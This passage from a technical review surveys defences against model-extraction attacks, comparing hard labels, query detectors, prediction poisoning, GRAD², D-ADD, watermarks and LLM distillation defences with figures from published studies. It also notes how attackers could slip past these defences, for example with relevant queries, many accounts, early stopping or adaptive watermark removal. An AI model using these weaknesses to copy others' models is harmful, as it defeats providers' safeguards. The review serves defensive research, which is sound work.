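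The bird result may also overstate the protection from hard labels. With soft labels, Atli and colleagues' surrogate in this test was 16 points less accurate than the one in their replication of Knockoff Nets. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) ran a similar test with pretrained VGG-16 surrogates and 50,000 queries. Hard labels reduced the surrogate's accuracy by 0.2% on CIFAR-10 and by at most 23.4% on birds. Their bird surrogate had reached 65.1% accuracy with soft labels, so it would still have reached at least 41% with hard labels, more than twice what Atli and colleagues measured.

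Krishna and colleagues found that hard labels caused losses of less than a point for BERT classifiers with two or three classes. Hard labels seem to protect a model best when it has many classes and the attacker has only irrelevant inputs. An attacker learns very little from a bird classifier's top class for a photograph of a truck, but the top class for a photograph of a bird is usually the correct species. Oliynyk and colleagues' pretrained surrogate also learned from hard labels, and it reached 95% on CIFAR-10 because its queries were relevant.

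Some providers withhold probabilities even though doing so makes their services less useful to honest customers. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) reported that two commercial language-model services, the OpenAI API and AI21 Studio, returned only 2% and 0.03% of the available probabilities, respectively.

### Detecting unusual queries

Many of the images that Knockoff Nets sends to a bird classifier are unlike those an honest user would send. Atli and colleagues built a detector for such queries by freezing a ResNet-101 with ImageNet weights and training a new final layer to separate the victim's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. Pretraining helped the defender as well as the attacker. In a comparison on birds using the smaller ResNet-34, a pretrained detector and one trained from scratch caught about the same share of attack queries, but the pretrained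 detector wrongly flagged 11% of honest queries, compared with 18% for the other.

| Victim | Attack queries flagged | Honest queries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Eye disease | 99% | 1% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 4% |
| Birds | 93% | 7% |
| Caltech-256 | 63% | 44% |

The results were almost the same when the attacker's photographs came from OpenImages, which the detector hadn't trained on. The detector fails on Caltech-256 because the victim model there recognises general objects, so legitimate users' queries look much like ImageNet photographs.

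Even with the bird detector, about 88% of flagged queries would be honest if attackers sent 1% of all queries. Out of a million queries, it would flag 9,300 from attackers and 69,300 from honest users.

The detector would also let through 7,000 of an attacker's 100,000 queries, and these are probably the most bird-like. In Knockoff Nets, about 6,000 real bird photographs were enough for a pretrained surrogate to reach 70.3%. The 7,000 queries would be less useful than those photographs because many wouldn't show birds. Even so, a good test of a detector should include training a pretrained surrogate on the queries it lets through.

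Atli and colleagues expect the detector to do no better than guessing when the attacker's queries resemble normal use, and argue that the same is true of any method that looks for out-of-distribution queries. The surrogate's pretrained weights don't change the detector's input, but they reduce the number of relevant queries an attacker has to find.

Krishna and colleagues tested two ways of recognising nonsense text. One was a classifier that used the BERT victim's internal features and logits to separate real inputs from the attacker's Wikipedia queries. It was 99.3% accurate on MNLI and 98.8% on SQuAD, and did about as well on random words, which it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy fell to 87.4% on real MNLI examples with their words shuffled. The provider would return a random answer to anything the classifier flagged. Krishna and colleagues recommend this defence only for tasks where attackers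 can't easily collect real queries, and warn that an attacker could design nonsense the classifier would miss.

In the other defence, Krishna and colleagues trained the victim on SQuAD 2.0, in which a third of the questions have no answer. This victim marked 97.2% of random-word queries and 78.6% of Wikipedia queries as unanswerable, so the attacker got few real answers. On answerable questions, the victim scored 82.1 F1 and the random-word surrogate only 26.6. The Wikipedia surrogate reached 67.6, even though the victim had answered only about a fifth of its queries. They expect this defence to slow attackers down but not stop them.

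### Altering the answers

Instead of refusing queries, a provider can change the probabilities slightly so that they mislead a surrogate. When a surrogate trains on an answer, its parameters move in some direction. Prediction poisoning looks for altered probabilities $\tilde y$ that turn this direction as far as possible from the one the true probabilities $y$ would give:

$$\max_{\tilde y}\left\lVert \frac{G^{\top}\tilde y}{\lVert G^{\top}\tilde y\rVert} - \frac{G^{\top}y}{\lVert G^{\top}y\rVert}\right\rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_k |\tilde y_k - y_k| \le \epsilon$$

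Row $k$ of $G$ is the direction in which training on class $k$ would move the parameters. The provider limits the total change in the probabilities to $\epsilon$. For example, changing the sparrow photograph's probabilities from 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02 to 0.50, 0.28 and 0.22 is a total change of 0.40.

The provider doesn't have the attacker's surrogate, so it calculates $G$ on a stand-in network. Orekondy and colleagues found that a stand-in with random weights worked best, even though the VGG-16 surrogates in their experiments had pretrained weights. The poisoned answers still harmed those surrogates, so pretraining doesn't fully protect a surrogate from this defence.

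Prediction poisoning reduced the surrogates' accuracy by 13–28% on birds and 30–53% on handwritten digits, while reducing the victim's own accuracy by 1–2%. The paper also reports increasing an attacker's error rate by up to 85 times, which is only possible if the undefended error is below 1.2%. Of the Knockoff Nets surrogates, only the one for handwritten digits had an error rate that low. It was a small network, and Orekondy and colleagues mention pretrained weights only for VGG-16. The 85-fold increase therefore probably comes from an easy task and a surrogate trained from scratch.

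Mazeika and colleagues tested both pretrained and randomly initialised surrogates, partly to see whether pretraining changes the results. Their defence, GRAD², moves probability from the classes that help the provider least to the one that pushes a surrogate's parameters furthest in a chosen direction. The direction is the same for every query, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out. They compared GRAD² with random noise, prediction poisoning and the method in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019), which mixes wrong answers into its replies to unusual queries. That paper also tested its defence on pretrained surrogates, which were ResNet-18s with ImageNet weights.

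The table shows the surrogate's accuracy when each defence lowers the victim's accuracy by one point. The related queries were ImageNet photographs from categories that overlap with the victim's classes.

| Task and surrogate's start | Queries | No defence | Random noise | Prediction poisoning | Adaptive misinformation | GRAD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | Related | 91.0% | 90.2% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 83.6% |
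| | Unrelated | 89.8% | 87.8% | 84.9% | 87.3% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-100, random | Related | 64.5% | 61.5% | 57.0% | 61.8% | 56.6% |
| | Unrelated | 55.5% | 49.1% | 47.8% | 52.4% | 44.8% |
| Birds, pretrained | Related | 59.7% | 51.5% | 50.4% | 46.2% | 45.9% |
| | Unrelated | 58.7% | 46.2% | 44.6% | 35.3% | 42.1% |

GRAD² lowered the scores of the pretrained bird surrogates by 14 to 17 points and those of the randomly initialised CIFAR surrogates by 7 to 11. These results give no evidence that pretraining protects the attacker, but the bird task has more classes and fewer training images, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the starting weights. Against the pretrained surrogates, prediction poisoning did only 1 or 2 points better than random noise. Adaptive misinformation was the strongest defence on birds when the queries were unrelated, but it lost much of its advantage when they were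 related.

These tests somewhat favoured GRAD², because Mazeika and colleagues trained the stand-in on the attacker's own queries and assumed that all of them arrive before the provider has to answer. They also found that attackers who adapt to the defence usually did worse when the changes were small, but kept more of their accuracy when the changes were large.

GRAD² harms honest users more than a one-point loss of accuracy suggests, because it also changes the probabilities they receive. When Mazeika and colleagues limited the average total change in those probabilities to 0.1, GRAD² lowered the accuracy of the bird surrogates by less than 2 points. Customers who need reliable confidence scores, for instance to decide when a machine should act on a prediction, therefore can't get them unless the provider gives up most of the protection.

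*Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* includes another test on birds with a pretrained surrogate. Each defence could change the output probabilities by a total of up to 0.9, enough to move 45% of the probability to other classes. The surrogate's accuracy fell from 38.9% to between 11.1% and 22.9%, depending on the defence. Two of the defences were also slow. Answering one bird query took 0.09 milliseconds without a defence, 44 with GRAD² and 121 with prediction poisoning. The study's own method, which replaces the stand-in network with a simple formula, added no measurable delay and held the surrogate's accuracy to 14.4%.

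### Random answers for suspicious accounts

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, combine detection with much heavier alteration. Their defence judges an account by its last 16 or 32 queries, because an honest customer may occasionally send something odd. It groups these queries by predicted class and compares the mean $\hat\mu_c$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma_c$ of their features with those of the victim's training images, $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$:

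$$d_c = \lVert \mu_c - \hat\mu_c\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\left[\Sigma_c + \hat\Sigma_c - 2\left(\Sigma_c\hat\Sigma_c\right)^{1/2}\right]$$

With a single feature, the distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the training photographs of sparrows have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An honest user's account with a mean of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 0.6 has a distance of 0.02, and an attacker's account with 1.2 and 1.0 has a distance of 0.89. The defence averages the distances over the classes, weighted by how many of the account's recent queries fall in each. If the average is above a threshold, the defence returns random labels to the account.

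This brought Knockoff Nets surrogates close to guessing. Their accuracy fell from 87.1% to 12.4% on CIFAR-10, from 49.3% to 3.2% on CIFAR-100, and from 82.4% to 6.9% on 17 species of flower. It worked equally well when the victim returned hard labels, where small changes to the probabilities offer no protection. The worst losses for the victim were 0.28 points on handwritten digits and 0.37 on CIFAR-100. (Mei and colleagues write that the worst loss was under 0.1%, which their own results contradict.)

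The D-ADD paper doesn't mention pretrained weights for any surrogate. This matters little for the queries that D-ADD catches, because a random label teaches even a pretrained network nothing about the victim. The paper's assumption that attackers have too few relevant images is more affected, because a pretrained surrogate needs fewer.

In one of their own tests, they gave an attacker 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to mix with unrelated queries. Under D-ADD, the surrogate trained on all the answers reached 27.5%, while one trained on only the 5,000 relevant images reached 70.5%. They count this as a success because the unrelated queries only hurt the attacker. But Oliynyk and colleagues' pretrained surrogate reached 89.1% with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and hard labels, and D-ADD would be unlikely to flag an account that sent only such images.

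Account-based defences are also weaker against an attacker who controls many accounts. Mei and colleagues acknowledge this but estimate that the attacker would need thousands of accounts, partly because they say a good Knockoff Nets copy takes 6 million queries. Their own Knockoff Nets experiments used between 15,620 and 60,000 queries. An attacker may be able to get thousands of accounts anyway, since Anthropic has accused three laboratories of using about 24,000.

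### Watermarks

Watermarking is meant to make copying provable, not to prevent it. Krishna and colleagues had their BERT victim models give a wrong answer to one query in every 1,000 and recorded those answers. A model that later gives the same wrong answers to the same queries probably learned them from the victim.

| Task | Surrogate's training | Score on the task | Planted answers repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
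| MNLI | No watermark, 3 passes | 77.8% | 2.8% |
| | Watermark, 3 passes | 77.3% | 52.8% |
| | Watermark, 10 passes | 76.8% | 87.2% |
| SQuAD | No watermark, 3 passes | 86.2 F1 | 0.0% |
| | Watermark, 3 passes | 86.3 F1 | 5.7% |
| | Watermark, 10 passes | 84.8 F1 | 74.7% |

The watermark survives in pretrained surrogates, but they need training to memorise it. After three passes through the data, the SQuAD surrogate had reached its best performance but had memorised only about 5 of 88 planted answers. Those five may still be useful evidence, since a surrogate without the watermark repeated none. But an attacker who starts with a pretrained model can stop training early, which may leave a weaker mark. Lukas and colleagues suspected this when their fingerprinting test missed a pretrained surrogate.

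A watermark barely changes the copy's scores on the task. It helps only if the owner can query the suspected copy, so it doesn't help against a copy that the attacker uses in private. Krishna and colleagues add that an attacker who expects a watermark can take steps to weaken it.

Honest customers also receive some of the planted wrong answers. Atli and colleagues point out that this may be unacceptable in, for example, a malware detector. They still conclude that watermarks and fingerprints deserve more study, because they don't think a provider selling large numbers of cheap queries can prevent extraction by a well-equipped attacker.

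Mazeika and colleagues used their method to plant a mark differently, altering answers to other queries so that a surrogate gave a chosen label to an image the attacker had never sent. So far they have done this only with full access to the attacker's network during training, and on CIFAR surrogates that started from random weights.

### Defences for chatbots

Liu and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark, the source of the earlier comparison of attacks on Llama models, also tests ten defences. Besides the five attacks in that comparison, it includes GAD, which trains the surrogate against a second network that learns to distinguish the surrogate's answers from the victim's. They tested the defences with only 1,000 queries and against at most three of the six attacks. In the main defence tests, the victim was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the surrogate started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B.

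Three of the defences try to make the victim's answers less useful for training. ADS steers the choice of each token, DOGe adjusts the layer that produces the tokens, and Trace Rewriting rewrites the finished answer. These are the surrogates' average accuracies on six public tests:

| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
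| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |

Only one combination of defence and attack changed the score by more than about a point. ADS lowered QEDKS's score by 3.5 points, but it lowered plain imitation's by less than a point and slightly raised SODA's. A developer who had tested ADS only against QEDKS would have overestimated its effectiveness.

The small effects don't necessarily mean that the defences failed. A defence can only take away what the surrogate would have learned from the victim, and Liu and colleagues don't report how accurate Qwen2.5-7B was beforehand. Write $A_0$ for that accuracy. The share of the attacker's gain that a defence removes is then

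$$\frac{A_{\text{undefended}} - A_{\text{defended}}}{A_{\text{undefended}} - A_0}$$

If $A_0$ were 57%, ADS would have removed 55% of what QEDKS gained. If it were 40%, ADS would have removed 15%.

How well detection worked also depended on the attack. Two detectors, MMD and SEAT, flagged every batch of QEDKS queries, which follow recognisable templates. MMD flagged none of the plain imitation batches and SEAT flagged 5%, since most of those queries were ordinary chatbot requests. Neither detector flagged a benign batch, but there were only four. PRADA, an older detector designed for artificial image queries, missed nearly everything.

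Three more defences hide a statistical watermark in the victim's text, but none left a consistent signal in the surrogates. The detector for one of them, Radioactivity, gave a QEDKS surrogate a p-value of about 0.00000003, which would normally be very strong evidence of a watermark. But it gave almost the same value to a QEDKS surrogate trained on text without the watermark, so something else must have triggered it. Liu and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks meant to remove such signals. There was little signal to remove, and both attacks cut the surrogate's similarity to the victim by more than half.

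The tenth defence, DuFFin, leaves the victim's answers unchanged. It tests a suspected copy on 508 multiple-choice questions and measures how often the copy's answers match the victim's. It ranked copies above other models in only 2 of 12 comparisons, whereas random guessing would do so in about 6.

The pretrained models' ancestry probably explains much of this. Three of the four models used as "unrelated" controls come from the victim's own developer, and one of them is the surrogates' starting point. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a relative of the victim, agreed with it on 70.5% of the questions without having trained on the attack's transfer set. Plain imitation of a thousand answers produced a surrogate that agreed on 25.2%, no improvement on the base model's 27.8% before the attack.
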